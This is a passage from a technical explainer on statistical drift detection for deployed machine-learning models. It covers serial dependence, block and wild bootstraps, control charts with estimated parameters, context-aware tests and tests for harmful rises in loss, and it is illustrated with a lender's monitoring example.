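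The alarms on the drift-free synthetic streams had another cause. The filter estimated the size of the noise as it ran, and while that estimate was settling, the average score rose slowly from about 90 to 96. Each new score was then higher than most of the last 250, which looked like drift. All 11 variants that learned the noise level raised an alarm in 60 of 60 runs. Eight variants with a fixed noise level did so in 1 to 3 runs, and starting the monitor after a longer warm-up removed the alarms. Any team that monitors a model while it is still learning may have this problem. On the real streams, the monitor raised an alarm in every run even with a fixed noise level.

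### The same rows in two orders

Shuffling a real dataset removes the dependence but keeps every row, so comparing results on the original and shuffled orders shows how much the order matters. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, made this comparison with classifiers frozen after training. Their detector tracks a classifier's recall and specificity, the shares of positive and negative examples it gets right, by averaging recent results with weights that fade exponentially with age. They set its threshold on shuffled streams so that 5% of runs without a change would raise at least one false alarm.

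The same threshold raised an alarm in 68% to 99% of runs on the Electricity and Airlines (flight delay) datasets when the rows kept their original order.

Prati and de Faria then tried to correct for the dependence. For an average with fading weights, the variance factor is

1 + 2 Σ a<sup>d</sup> ρ<sub>d</sub>,

where a is the fading factor (0.98 here) and ρ<sub>d</sub> is the correlation between results d steps apart. This works well as a description of the noise: for the error rate on Electricity, the formula gives 8.8 and the measured factor was 9.0. The whole correlation curve matters, though. For recall on Electricity, the factor is 20.8. Someone who knew only the correlation between neighbours and assumed that it fades geometrically, as in the temperature example, would get 5.3.

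Dividing the detector's statistics by the square root of this factor had the following effect:

| | Electricity | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in original order, no correction | 99% | 73–78% |
| False alarms in original order, with correction | 22–25% | 45–51% |
| Artificial fault detected, no correction | 91–97% | 91–95% |
| Artificial fault detected, with correction | 9–29% | 60–81% |

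The correction removed about four fifths of the excess false alarms on Electricity and two fifths on Airlines. The high detection rates without the correction are little evidence that the detector recognises faults, because a detector that raises an alarm in 99% of unchanged runs will also raise one in most faulty runs. With the correction, the detector missed most of the faults on Electricity.

The test also favoured the correction, because the researchers computed the factor from the whole sequence, including rows that a deployed detector would not have seen yet. When they used only the 600 steps before monitoring began, the false-alarm rate stayed at 56% to 74%, because such a short stretch misses the long-range correlations. Prati and de Faria attribute the remaining alarms to real drift in the two datasets, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of drift from those of dependence.

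Many published false-alarm rates, including Singh's, describe the shuffled case, and a stream in its natural order may give very different results.

### Shuffling blocks and counting lags

An ordinary permutation test shuffles individual rows, which removes the correlation between successive rows that makes real batches vary. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, point out that permuting time series in this way produces too many false positives.

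A block permutation cuts the sequence into blocks of successive rows and shuffles the blocks, which preserves the correlation within each block and breaks it only between blocks. The blocks must be much longer than the distance over which rows are correlated. For example, with φ = 0.9 and a batch of 500, the variance factor is 18.6, slightly below the limit of 19 for very long batches.

| Block length | Variance factor that the shuffles reproduce | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
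|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary permutation) | 1 | 65% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 22% |
| 50 | 15.4 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 17.2 | 6% |

Long blocks leave few pieces to shuffle. If the lender shuffles whole days, its 30,000 reference rows make 60 blocks, and today's batch adds one more. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/61, or 1.6%, so the test can never raise an alarm at the lender's 0.34% level.

A detector that uses a formula for its threshold can instead replace the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which includes the correlations. Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead (2024), in *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks*, give this option for a monitor that tracks the sum of the last h readings of each sensor. It estimates each sensor's mean and variance from m historical readings. If γ<sub>j</sub> is the covariance between readings j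 steps apart, the long-run variance is

ordinary variance + 2 Σ K(j/l) γ<sub>j</sub>.

The weight K(j/l) is often the Bartlett kernel, which equals 1 − j/l for lags below l and zero otherwise. For the temperature series, a Bartlett cutoff of l gives exactly the same variance factor as blocks of length l, so the table above applies to both methods.

A longer cutoff captures more of the correlation but makes the estimate noisier. With a cutoff of l and m historical readings, the relative standard error is about √(4l/3m). For a cutoff of 100, this is 7% with 30,000 readings and 37% with 1,000.

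### Random weights for the maximum mean discrepancy

For MMD, Chwialkowski and colleagues propose the wild bootstrap, which leaves every row in its place:

1. Compute the MMD for the real data.
2. Generate a random weight for every row, in such a way that neighbouring rows get similar weights. One recipe is W<sub>t</sub> = e<sup>−1/l</sup> W<sub>t−1</sub> + √(1 − e<sup>−2/l</sup>) × (a standard normal random number). Subtract the average weight within each sample.
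3. Multiply the similarity of each pair of rows by both rows' weights, and compute the MMD again from the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and set the threshold at the value that a fraction α of the results exceed.

The random weights cancel out any real difference between the samples on average. Neighbouring rows get nearly the same weight, so a stretch of rows that deviates together in the data also does so in the simulated statistic. The parameter l corresponds to the block length, and weights l rows apart have a correlation of 0.37.

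Choosing l too small raises the false-alarm rate. For a simple mean with φ = 0.9 in a large sample, l = 20 gives a variance factor of 12.9 instead of the correct 19, so a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm about 11% of the time. With l = 100, the rate is about 6%.

Chwialkowski and colleagues prove that the type I error approaches α as the samples grow, whereas an ordinary permutation test on exchangeable rows keeps it at or below α at every sample size. Their proof also requires that the two samples are stationary and independent of each other, and that the correlation between observations fades quickly as they get further apart. A lender's stream continues directly from its reference sample, so the two are only approximately independent unless there is a gap between them. The paper also describes a version that skips the subtraction in step 2. In its experiments, this version approximated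 the null distribution better but tended to miss more real differences.

### Modelling the correlation

If a simple model describes the dependence, a detector can remove it. For the temperature series, the difference y<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>t</sub> − φx<sub>t−1</sub> contains only the independent noise of day t. Statisticians call this step prewhitening. A detector for independent data can then monitor y.

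Prewhitening also shows that dependence slows detection. If the mean of x jumps by δ, the mean of y rises by δ on the first day but stays only (1 − φ)δ above its old level afterward, because subtracting φx<sub>t−1</sub> removes most of the change. At φ = 0.9, a tenth of the jump remains. The noise variance also falls, from σ² in x to 0.19σ² in y. The evidence per day is proportional to the squared shift divided by the noise variance, so each later day provides 0.01/0.19, or 1/19, of the evidence of an independent observation. By Lorden's formula, a change not detected on the first day therefore takes about 19 times as long to detect as it would with independent data. Raising the threshold can restore the false-alarm rate but cannot recover the lost evidence.

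The first day provides as much evidence as 100 later ones here, since its shift is ten times larger. A standard detector run on prewhitened data doesn't give it this weight. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, built a detector that does. It models each value as a weighted sum of the previous p values plus noise (an AR(p) model) and computes the exact evidence for a change at every possible starting time.

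To set the threshold, the user estimates the AR(p) model from a stretch of data without changes, then simulates many streams from it. For each stream, the user estimates the model again from an initial stretch of the same length, runs the detector on the rest, and records the highest score. The threshold is the value that a fraction α of these maxima exceed. Estimating the model again for each stream makes the threshold allow for errors in the estimated model.

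In simulations with a 5% probability of false alarm over 10,000 steps, the detector found changes faster than prewhitening when the correlation was strong. It lost this advantage when the initial stretch was short, and with strong correlation it could then be slower than a detector that ignored the correlation. Choosing p too small did much more harm than choosing it too large.

Fan and colleagues also ran three detectors on data from telecommunications equipment, in three series of about 800,000 values each. They set all three thresholds for a 1% probability of false alarm (PFA) over a million steps, which required a much higher threshold for the detector that ignores correlation.

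| Series | Alarms, correlation ignored | Alarms, prewhitened | Alarms, AR(p) detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 |

For changes that both detectors found, the one that ignores correlation took an average of 29, 6 and 42 steps to detect them in the three series, and the AR(p) detector took 2, 1 and 6. These shorter delays are good evidence that modelling the correlation helps. The alarm counts are weaker evidence because the series have no record of true changes. The 1% limit holds only if the model fitted to the first 1,000 values also describes the other 799,000. The method handles only one series at a time and has no term for seasons, so the lender could apply it to its daily counts but not to whole applications.

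### Fewer rows, or history in its original order

Thinning, the remedy that Han and colleagues tested, requires only a guess at how far the correlation reaches, not a model of the dependence. In the temperature series with φ = 0.9, keeping every 20th value reduces the correlation between neighbours to 0.12, and a nominal 5% test then raises a false alarm about 8% of the time. A batch of 500 keeps only 25 values, but the variance of their mean is only about a third higher than that of all 500, because with correlation this strong, most of the discarded values carried little new information.

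The delay can still be long. Han and colleagues added a lasting change to the forecasting streams and monitored the pretrained models' errors with an e-detector that received every 96th score. The detector raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs with the change and in 8 of 45 without it. The median delay was 405 to 501 steps, or 17 to 21 days for hourly data.

A shorter test in the same study favours monitoring the frozen model's errors over those of the adapting filter. Within 960 steps of the change, an e-detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none on the filter's. The filter had adapted to it within one forecast horizon, so its errors no longer showed the change.

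The lender can also set the threshold without any modelling, using its own history in the original order. It computes the detector's statistic for each past day against the remaining days and uses the highest value as the threshold. If the days are exchangeable, a new day has a 1 in 61 chance of exceeding all 60 past ones. This holds however the applicants within a day depend on each other, so it covers the case in which the share of self-employed applicants varies from day to day. The target of one false alarm in 295 days requires 294 past days, or about 147,000 applications.

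Historical data in its original order also contains any drift that happened at the time, which raises the threshold. When Prati and de Faria set their thresholds on streams in the original order, the false alarms disappeared, but the detectors had almost no power to detect the artificial fault.

### Seasons and slow change

Before measuring the correlations for their correction, Prati and de Faria subtracted a moving average over 1,001 arrivals so that slow movements did not count as noise. Without this step, the false-alarm rate and the power to detect drift both fell to nearly zero. Analysts often have to choose whether to treat a slow movement as noise or as drift, because the data alone don't show which it is.

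Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data*, argue that stationarity is the wrong definition of "no drift" for dependent data. Stationarity describes all the histories that could have happened, but a lender, for example, observes only one. In one of their examples, a signal starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability and switches sign exactly once, at a random time. Both values are equally likely at any given moment, so the process is stationary. Yet each signal has an obvious jump, and a model trained before the jump would be wrong after it. They conclude that drift should be defined as a property of the single observed history.

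Hinder and colleagues also describe a limit on what a detector can learn about the current distribution. With independent data, the lender could estimate today's distribution as precisely as it liked by collecting more rows today. With dependent data, more frequent sampling may not help much. Measuring the temperature every second instead of every hour, for example, gives little extra information about how warm the day could have been. A longer window adds information, but it also mixes in any drift. For many stationary processes, long-run averages converge to the true mean, but they note that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

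Suppose the lender's share of self-employed applicants follows a yearly cycle between 18% and 22%, and its 60-day reference sample comes from a period when the share was near 20%. In the high season, the score of the lender's CUSUM chart would grow by about 400 if nothing stopped it, far more than the alarm threshold of 37. The chart therefore raises an alarm every year, and the chart that detects falls raises one in the low season. Shuffling the 60 days in blocks or estimating their long-run variance would not prevent this, because the reference sample does not show the cycle.

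A lender with two years of data could compare this January with last January. That removes the regular part of the seasonal cycle, but a rise that has happened only once before may be seasonal or a coincidence, and seasonal patterns also vary from year to year. Three years of data contain only three Januaries, so a threshold for January would be based on three observations, even if each one includes 15,000 applications.

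## When the reference sample is small

Three Januaries are a very small reference sample, but the lender can also have too small a sample when it has plenty of data. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that if the detector uses the model itself, the rows that trained the model are unsuitable as a reference. A lender with 30,000 past applications may therefore have only the few thousand it held back from training. If the lender computes a statistic once a day, it gets only one reference score a day, so 30,000 applications collected over 60 days provide only 60 scores.

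### One sample, used every day

Suppose the lender has 2,000 reference rows and tests every day, at the 5% level, whether the share of self-employed applicants has changed. The test allows for chance error in both the batch and the reference sample. But the lender compares each new batch with the same reference sample, so an error in that sample never averages out.

Suppose the true self-employed share is 20%, but the share in the reference sample is 21.8%. About one sample in 22 is off by at least this much. The test then raises a false alarm on about 12% of days for as long as the lender keeps the sample. It also detects a jump to 25% on only 36% of days, compared with 71% if the sample had the right share. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, by Jones, Champ and Rigdon, also reports that estimating parameters can cause substantially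 more false alarms and still make a detector less sensitive.

The 5% is a marginal false-alarm rate, an average over all the reference samples the lender might have drawn. The conditional rate is the rate for the detector the lender actually has. In this example it is 2.9% if the sample has exactly the right share and 12% for the unlucky sample. Cobb and colleagues define their target ARL conditional on the reference sample in hand, but their simulation can only draw from that sample, so an unrepresentative sample still distorts the thresholds.

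### The true rate behind a stated 5%

If the threshold is one of the reference scores, a short calculation gives the spread of the conditional false-alarm rate. Suppose the lender has 100 independent reference scores, where higher scores mean more unusual data, and uses the fifth largest as its threshold.

1. For each reference score, consider the chance that a new score exceeds it. If the scores are continuous, these 100 chances behave like 100 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.
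2. The largest score has the smallest chance, and the fifth largest has the fifth smallest. The detector's true false-alarm rate is therefore the fifth smallest of 100 random numbers.
3. That rate is above x exactly when at most four of the 100 numbers fall below x, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of this.

The true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 96) distribution, with a mean of 5/101, or 4.95%, and a standard deviation of 2.1%. About 9% of lenders in this position have a true rate above 8%, and 2.4% have one above 10%. If a company had 40 such models, three or four would have a rate above 8%, and nobody could tell which ones from the reference scores alone.

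If the threshold is the k-th largest of n reference scores, the true false-alarm rate varies across reference samples with a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its standard deviation is roughly its mean divided by √k, so the precision depends on k, the number of reference scores at or above the threshold, and not on n alone. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) apply this result to conformal p-values, which rank new scores among the reference scores. They note that even with 1,600 reference scores, the true rate can easily be above 1.5% when the stated rate is 1%. Under the Beta distribution, this happens for about 3% of reference samples.

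Combining many p-values from one reference sample makes the problem worse. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values in a batch. Bates and colleagues prove that if the batch is three times as large as the reference sample, and both are large, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. For one reference sample in ten, the rate is above 71%. Any two of the p-values have a correlation of only about 1/n, but each is correlated with about 3n others, so the variance of the sum is four times what it would be if they were independent. The paper gives a corrected threshold that brings the average false alarm rate back to 5%, but one reference sample in ten would still have a rate above about 14%.

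### Long averages and early alarms

If the lender uses the largest of its 100 scores as the threshold, the run length has a simple distribution. The detector has raised no alarm by step t exactly when the largest of all 100 + t scores is one of the first 100. Every position is equally likely, so

P(no alarm by step t) = 100/(100 + t).

Half of these detectors have therefore raised a false alarm by step 100. The mean run length across detectors is the sum, over all t ≥ 0, of the probability that a detector has raised no alarm by step t, and that sum is infinite. Each detector has a finite ARL, but about 1% of reference samples contain a score so extreme that the ARL is above 10,000 steps, and a few such detectors dominate the average.

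Iguchi, Stewart and Chicken (2025), in *Profile monitoring of random functions with Gaussian process basis expansions*, studied this kind of threshold as part of a method for monitoring whole curves. They prove that if the limit is the k-th most extreme of n reference scores, the ARL averaged over reference samples is exactly n/(k − 1). For the fifth most extreme of 100 scores, this gives 25 steps, although the average false-alarm rate of 4.95% would suggest about 20. They also prove that the run length approaches a geometric distribution only as the reference sample grows. The table shows the effect on detectors that all have an average ARL of 200 days.

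| Reference scores | Threshold | Half have raised a false alarm by day | Detectors whose own ARL is below 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd largest | 83 | 40% |
| 400 | 3rd largest | 104 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 6th largest | 122 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 11th largest | 130 | 1% |
| Unlimited | exact | 138 | 0% |

When there is little historical data, Iguchi and colleagues fit a normal distribution to part of it and simulate a much larger reference sample. The threshold is then no longer limited to the coarse steps that a few scores allow, but it depends on the normal assumption and the fitted parameters.

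### How much data control charts need

Factory engineers faced this problem long before anyone monitored machine-learning models. A control chart plots measurements of a product and raises an alarm when one falls outside its control limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the data are normal and the limits are exact, the false-alarm rate is 0.27% and the ARL is 370. In *Effect of Total Sample Size on Level of Significance* (1952), Proschan and Savage calculated that the rate is above 1% when engineers estimate the limits from only three groups of 10 to 20 measurements.

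The usual advice was to collect 20 to 30 groups of five. Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, found that 30 groups raise the average false-alarm rate to 0.38%. That suggests an alarm about every 265 groups, yet the simulated ARL was 403. The standard deviation of the run length was 563, whereas it would be about equal to the mean if the alarms were independent. Using the same limits over and over had produced many short runs and a few extremely long ones. For charts of single measurements, the simulations gave:

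| Reference measurements | ARL | Standard deviation of run length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 |
| 1,000 | 388 | 409 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 |
| Exact limits | 370 | 370 |

Quesenberry recommended a reference sample of at least 300 single measurements and, in a 1993 journal article, about 400/(n − 1) groups of n. With these sample sizes, a chart performs well on average over reference samples. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues (*The difficulty in designing Shewhart X-bar and X control charts with estimated parameters*, 2015) measured how much the ARL varies from one user's reference sample to another's, and concluded that no realistic sample size gives confidence that a chart's own ARL is close to the target. Charts that monitor a standard deviation often need several thousand measurements, according to *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed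 Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020). *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) reviews the earlier studies. Such reviews conclude that charts with estimated parameters perform less predictably, according to Zwetsloot and Woodall in *Head to Head Comparative Study of Control Charts*.

Charts that accumulate evidence are especially sensitive to an error in the estimated mean. The share of self-employed applicants estimated from the lender's 30,000 reference rows has a standard error of 0.23 percentage points, or about 1.2 applicants a day. In the daily test with a threshold of 26, an error of this size raises the false-alarm rate only from 0.44% to 0.47%. A CUSUM chart adds the same error to its score every day. By Siegmund's formula, this reduces the ARL of the lender's pair of charts from 295 days to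 about 210, and an error twice as large reduces it to about 108. With 5,000 reference rows, an error of one standard error reduces it to about 80.

### Thresholds that hold for most reference samples

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011) show in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* that adjusting the threshold until the average ARL is right moves it in the wrong direction. The few extremely long runs inflate the average, so the correction lowers the threshold and produces even more charts with a short ARL.

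A better requirement is that the detector's own false-alarm rate stays within the limit for, say, 90% of reference samples. Does and colleagues strongly recommend this approach, which they credit to Albers and Kallenberg. If the threshold is one of the reference scores, the lender can use the Beta distribution to choose which one. With 100 scores and a 5% limit, the lender must use the second largest instead of the fifth. The false-alarm rate then averages 2%. At that rate, the test would detect a shift of two standard deviations in a normally distributed score about 48% of the time, compared with 64% at a true rate of 5%.

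This choice covers one significance level fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid at all levels at once for 90% of reference samples, which they call calibration-conditional validity. These are useful for a lender that tests many features with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, where the level depends on the data. However, they are larger than the original p-values. With 1,000 reference scores, 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. The lender's 0.34% level is below that minimum, so no score could trigger an alarm.

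For a CUSUM chart, no simple distribution is available. Gandy and Kvaløy use a bootstrap, which estimates the effect of a limited sample by simulating new samples from it:

1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the reference sample, and compute the threshold that would give the target ARL if these estimates were exact.
2. Draw a simulated reference sample of the same size from the estimated distribution, and estimate the mean and standard deviation again.
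3. For a chart with the new estimates, compute the threshold that appears to be right and the one that gives the target ARL on data from step 1's distribution. The difference is the error that a sample of this size causes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and raise the original threshold enough to cover the error in 90% of the repetitions.

With 50 reference observations and a target ARL of 100, more than 20% of unadjusted charts had an ARL below 50, and only about half reached 100. After the adjustment, about 90% reached 100, and the charts detected a real change only slightly later. When the data followed an exponential distribution, the version that assumes normal data did not meet its guarantee. Redrawing from the actual observations in step 2 worked much better, especially with 500 observations.

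Does and colleagues note that the bootstrap gives a different limit on each run, so they recommend averaging about 100 runs. For charts that don't accumulate past observations and whose data are normally distributed, Faraz's *An exact method for designing Shewhart and S2 control charts* gives simple formulas to use instead of the bootstrap.

To keep an ARL of at least 295 days for 90% of reference samples of 30,000 rows, the lender has to raise the threshold of its CUSUM charts from 37 to about 46. If the estimated share is accurate, the average delay in detecting a rise to 22% grows moderately, from about eight days to ten, and the ARL grows to about 920 days.

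### Letting the reference sample grow

A self-starting chart adds each new observation to the reference sample, so an unrepresentative early sample matters less and less. Quesenberry's version, the Q-chart, begins with the third measurement. It compares each measurement with the earlier ones and converts the result to a value that has exactly a standard normal distribution while the process is stable. These values are independent, so past false alarms do not make new ones more likely. Conformal p-values that rank each score among all earlier ones are also independent, and they do not require normal data.

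A growing reference sample makes the number of false alarms per year vary less. A lender that tests daily at the 5% level expects about 18 a year. The standard deviation is about 4 with a growing reference sample and about 9 with 100 fixed reference scores, because the true false-alarm rate then differs between lenders.

Wu's chart, whose run length is exactly geometric, uses a related idea. It marks each observation that exceeds a cutoff and looks for clusters of marks. While the distribution is unchanged, every order of the marks is equally likely, so the limits depend only on the number of marks so far, not on an estimated distribution.

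Drift can enter the reference sample before the detector raises an alarm, as happens when a CUSUM chart compares new data with a running average of the stream.

Does and colleagues describe a remedy by Capizzi and Masarotto, who delay the updates. Suppose the share of self-employed applicants rises to 22%, and each day's data are held for ten days before joining the average. The score of the lender's CUSUM chart grows by about five a day and passes the alarm threshold of 37 on about the eighth day. An alarm during the ten days keeps the suspicious data out of the average. The delay helps little against a drift that takes months, because each day's data look normal when they enter. A lender that updates its reference sample should therefore also keep the original and compare the two from time to time.

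### Pooling, assumptions and coarser statistics

A company with 40 models and 100 reference scores for each could pool them into 4,000. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would then be based on 200 scores instead of five, and the relative error from sampling would fall from 43% to 7%. But pooling assumes that the scores of all models have the same distribution. If the scores are normally distributed and the standard deviation is one and a half times as large in half of the models, the pooled threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 8.2% in those models and 1.8% in the rest. This difference between models is about as large as the sampling error that pooling removed. Dividing each model's scores by their own standard deviation removes most of the difference, and 100 scores are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within about 7%.

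Assuming a shape for the score distribution also reduces the data needed. For normal scores and a limit three standard deviations above the mean, estimating the mean and standard deviation sets the limit as precisely as picking one of the reference scores, with about a twelfth of the data. But if the scores follow an exponential distribution, the false-alarm rate is 1.8% instead of 0.135%, almost 14 times as high. For large reference samples, Does and colleagues recommend limits that assume no distribution, and for small ones, limits based on the normal distribution or another that fits.

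A coarser statistic has fewer quantities to estimate. With 200 reference rows and batches of 500, the chi-square approximation puts the 5% threshold for PSI at 0.12 with ten bins and 0.04 with three. The three-bin test can therefore detect much smaller movements between bins, but it misses any change within a bin. The equivalent choice for a CUSUM chart is to design it for larger changes. With 5,000 reference rows, an error of one standard error reduced the ARL of the lender's charts from 295 days to about 80. If the charts were designed for a jump to 25% instead of a rise to 22%, the same error would reduce the ARL only to about 155 days.

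### How many reference points a rate needs

When the threshold is one of the reference scores, the number of scores the lender needs is roughly k/α, where α is the false-alarm rate and k is the number of reference scores at or above the threshold. The value of k depends on how much certainty the lender wants:

| Requirement | k | Scores needed | For a rate of 5% | For one false alarm in 295 days |
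|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right rate on average over reference samples | 1 | 1/α − 1 | 19 | 294 |
| 90% confidence that the true rate is at most α | 1 | 2.3/α | 45 | 679 |
| The same, with a true rate that averages 70% of α | 10 | 14/α | 280 | 4,190 |
| Standard deviation of the true rate is 20% of α | 25 | 25/α | 500 | 7,375 |
| Standard deviation of the true rate is 10% of α | 100 | 100/α | 2,000 | 29,500 |

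The second row uses the fewest scores that can support any 90% guarantee. With so few scores, the true false-alarm rate averages less than half of α, which greatly reduces the detector's power. About 25/α scores is a sensible default for a threshold that stays in use for a long time. The numbers are for independent scores, so a lender whose daily scores are correlated needs more days of data.

With only 60 past days of scores, the lowest upper limit the lender can put on its false-alarm rate with 90% confidence is 3.8%. Its target is one false alarm in 295 days, for which the 25/α rule would require 20 years of daily scores. For now, it has to compute the threshold from its 30,000 individual applications, by a formula or by simulation, and assume that applicants on the same day are independent.

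## Testing only for changes that matter

A threshold can have exactly the right false-alarm rate and still produce mostly useless alarms. The lender's 0.34% applies to days when applicants come from the same distribution as the reference sample, and there may be few such days, because wages rise and people apply at different hours in summer. Cobb and Van Looveren call strict tests of equality unrealistic for this reason. A day's data are also usually less varied than the training data, so even a well-calibrated and powerful detector can be of little use.

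### Small differences in large batches

The problem grows with the amount of data, because the threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test falls towards zero as the batch and the reference sample get larger. The last column shows the rise in all incomes that the test detects at least about half the time, assuming the logarithm of income is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

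| Batch | Reference sample | KS threshold at 5% | Detectable rise in incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30,000 | 0.061 | 8% |
| 5,000 | 30,000 | 0.021 | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 0.0099 | 1.2% |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.0027 | 0.3% |

An ordinary 3% pay rise creates a gap of about 0.024 between the two cumulative distributions. The test rarely detects this gap in a batch of 500 but almost always does in a batch of 50,000. The alarm is statistically correct, but the rise probably changes few loan decisions. A stricter significance level barely helps. At one in a million, the threshold for a batch of 50,000 is only 0.020, and the test detects the pay rise at least 86% of the time.

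The lender could instead set a tolerance and treat any true gap up to 0.05 as no change. It would then add 0.05 to the KS threshold and, for a batch of 50,000, raise an alarm when the measured distance exceeds 0.06. The false-alarm rate is then at most about 5% for every true gap within the tolerance. The fixed distance thresholds in monitoring tools don't include the KS threshold's allowance for sampling noise.

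But distance is a poor measure of harm. Most of the detectors in *When to Trust a PFN* raised alarms on a shift that had improved accuracy. To avoid such alarms, the lender has to include harmless shifts in the null hypothesis.

### Changes that a declared context explains

Suppose 30% of the lender's evening applicants are self-employed, compared with 15% of daytime applicants. A third of applications normally arrive in the evening, which gives the usual 20% overall. On a day when half arrive in the evening, the expected share is 22.5%, and the lender's 5% test raises an alarm about 29% of the time, even though neither group of applicants has changed.

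Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, let the user declare a context variable, such as the time of day, whose distribution may change. The null hypothesis is that rows with the same context have the same distribution as before. The test borrows its method from research on treatment effects:

1. Set aside the contexts of about a quarter of the new rows.
2. For each of these contexts, compute a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) that gives weight mainly to old and new rows with a similar context. Average the results.
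3. Train a classifier to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that a row belongs to the new batch.
4. Reassign the rows to "old" and "new" at random with these probabilities, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times to get a p-value.

Step 4 replaces the ordinary shuffle because that shuffle would mix evening rows into a daytime batch and erase the difference that the null hypothesis allows. The printed algorithm does not add the 1 that keeps a permutation p-value above zero.

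In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts made an ordinary MMD test raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test kept its stated false-alarm rate. A simpler remedy is to select reference rows whose contexts match the new batch. This worked well with a single numerical context but failed when the context was an image classifier's six predicted probabilities, because the method requires estimating how common each combination is.

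Declaring a context can also increase power. Suppose the self-employed share falls from 30% to 15% in the evening and rises from 15% to 22.5% in the daytime. The overall share stays at 20%, so the lender's ordinary test cannot detect the change, but a comparison within each period can. In the image experiment, the context-aware test was more powerful than ordinary MMD when one or two of the six classes had changed, and equally powerful when three or more had.

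The test assumes that rows are independent once their contexts are known, that the classifier in step 3 is accurate, and that every context in the new batch also occurs in the reference sample. A night-time batch provides no information about daytime faults.

A badly chosen context can hide a real fault. Suppose the lender declares the applicant's device as context, and a software bug then blocks the application form on phones. Phone applicants disappear, but applicants on other devices look the same as before. The detector treats the loss of phone applicants as a permitted change and raises no alarm. A separate count of applications per device would reveal the bug.

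### A limit on the rise in loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas define harm directly, as a rise of more than a chosen tolerance in the model's expected loss. The loss might be the error rate, and it must be bounded. Their test has three steps:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the original loss from labelled data that the model has not been trained on.
2. As labels arrive from deployment, compute a lower confidence bound on the current loss that is valid at all times at once.
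3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The rows must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then corrupted the images, with a tolerance of 10%. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the mildest corruption to a human eye, but it was the only one that consistently harmed the classifier. A detector that compares images could easily misjudge which of these changes are most harmful.

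They also gave a conformal test martingale a score based on the true labels, so that poor predictions counted as unusual. In a simulation, the share of one class drifted slowly from 10% to 45%, which was harmless, or from 50% to 85%, which was harmful. The martingale behaved much the same in both cases. When the harmful shift was present from the first row, the martingale did not grow, because the rows were exchangeable. A test of exchangeability therefore doesn't become a test for harm just because its score reflects losses.

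The tolerance makes detection slower. Suppose the error rate was 10% before monitoring and is 20% from the start of monitoring. A test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% needs, on average, at least about ln(20)/I labelled examples, where I is the information each example provides for distinguishing the actual error rate from the highest rate the null hypothesis allows.

| Null hypothesis | Highest error rate without an alarm | Labelled examples needed, at least |
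|---|---|---|
| No rise | 10% | 70 |
| Rise of up to 5 points | 15% | 330 |
| Same, with the original rate estimated from 1,000 rows | about 17.5% | 1,430 |

The last row uses the margin of about 2.5 points that Podkopaev and Ramdas added for 1,000 source rows in a simulation. With that margin, a rise of 6 points would usually never cause an alarm, even though the lender defines it as harmful. The lender can avoid the margin by setting an absolute limit, such as an error rate of 15%, which doesn't depend on the original rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes the same trade-off for a detector of harmful shifts, whose expected delay is longer when the rise in loss is smaller.

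A long healthy period slows detection further if the distribution may drift, because the test then tracks the average loss since monitoring began. If the error rate doubles from 10% to 20% after 10,000 examples, the average reaches 15% only after another 10,000. Zhang and colleagues, whose method needs fewer labels, also test an average over all steps so far. Starting a new test at every step reduces this delay but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length (ARL) is only guaranteed to be at least 20 examples. To guarantee an ARL of 20,000, that chance must be 0.005% for each test.

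The error rate can also rise when the model is as good as before. Suppose the lender's model identifies 70% of the borrowers who default and 95% of those who repay. If the share of defaulters rises from 10% to 20%, the error rate rises from 7.5% to 10%. Prati and de Faria monitor the two percentages separately, and their detector raised no excess false alarms under such shifts, whereas detectors based on the error rate did. Whether the rise counts as harm depends on which response the lender is considering. Retraining may achieve little if the model still separates the two groups as well as before, but the lender loses more money and may want to lend less.

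### Adapting to mild shifts in the inputs

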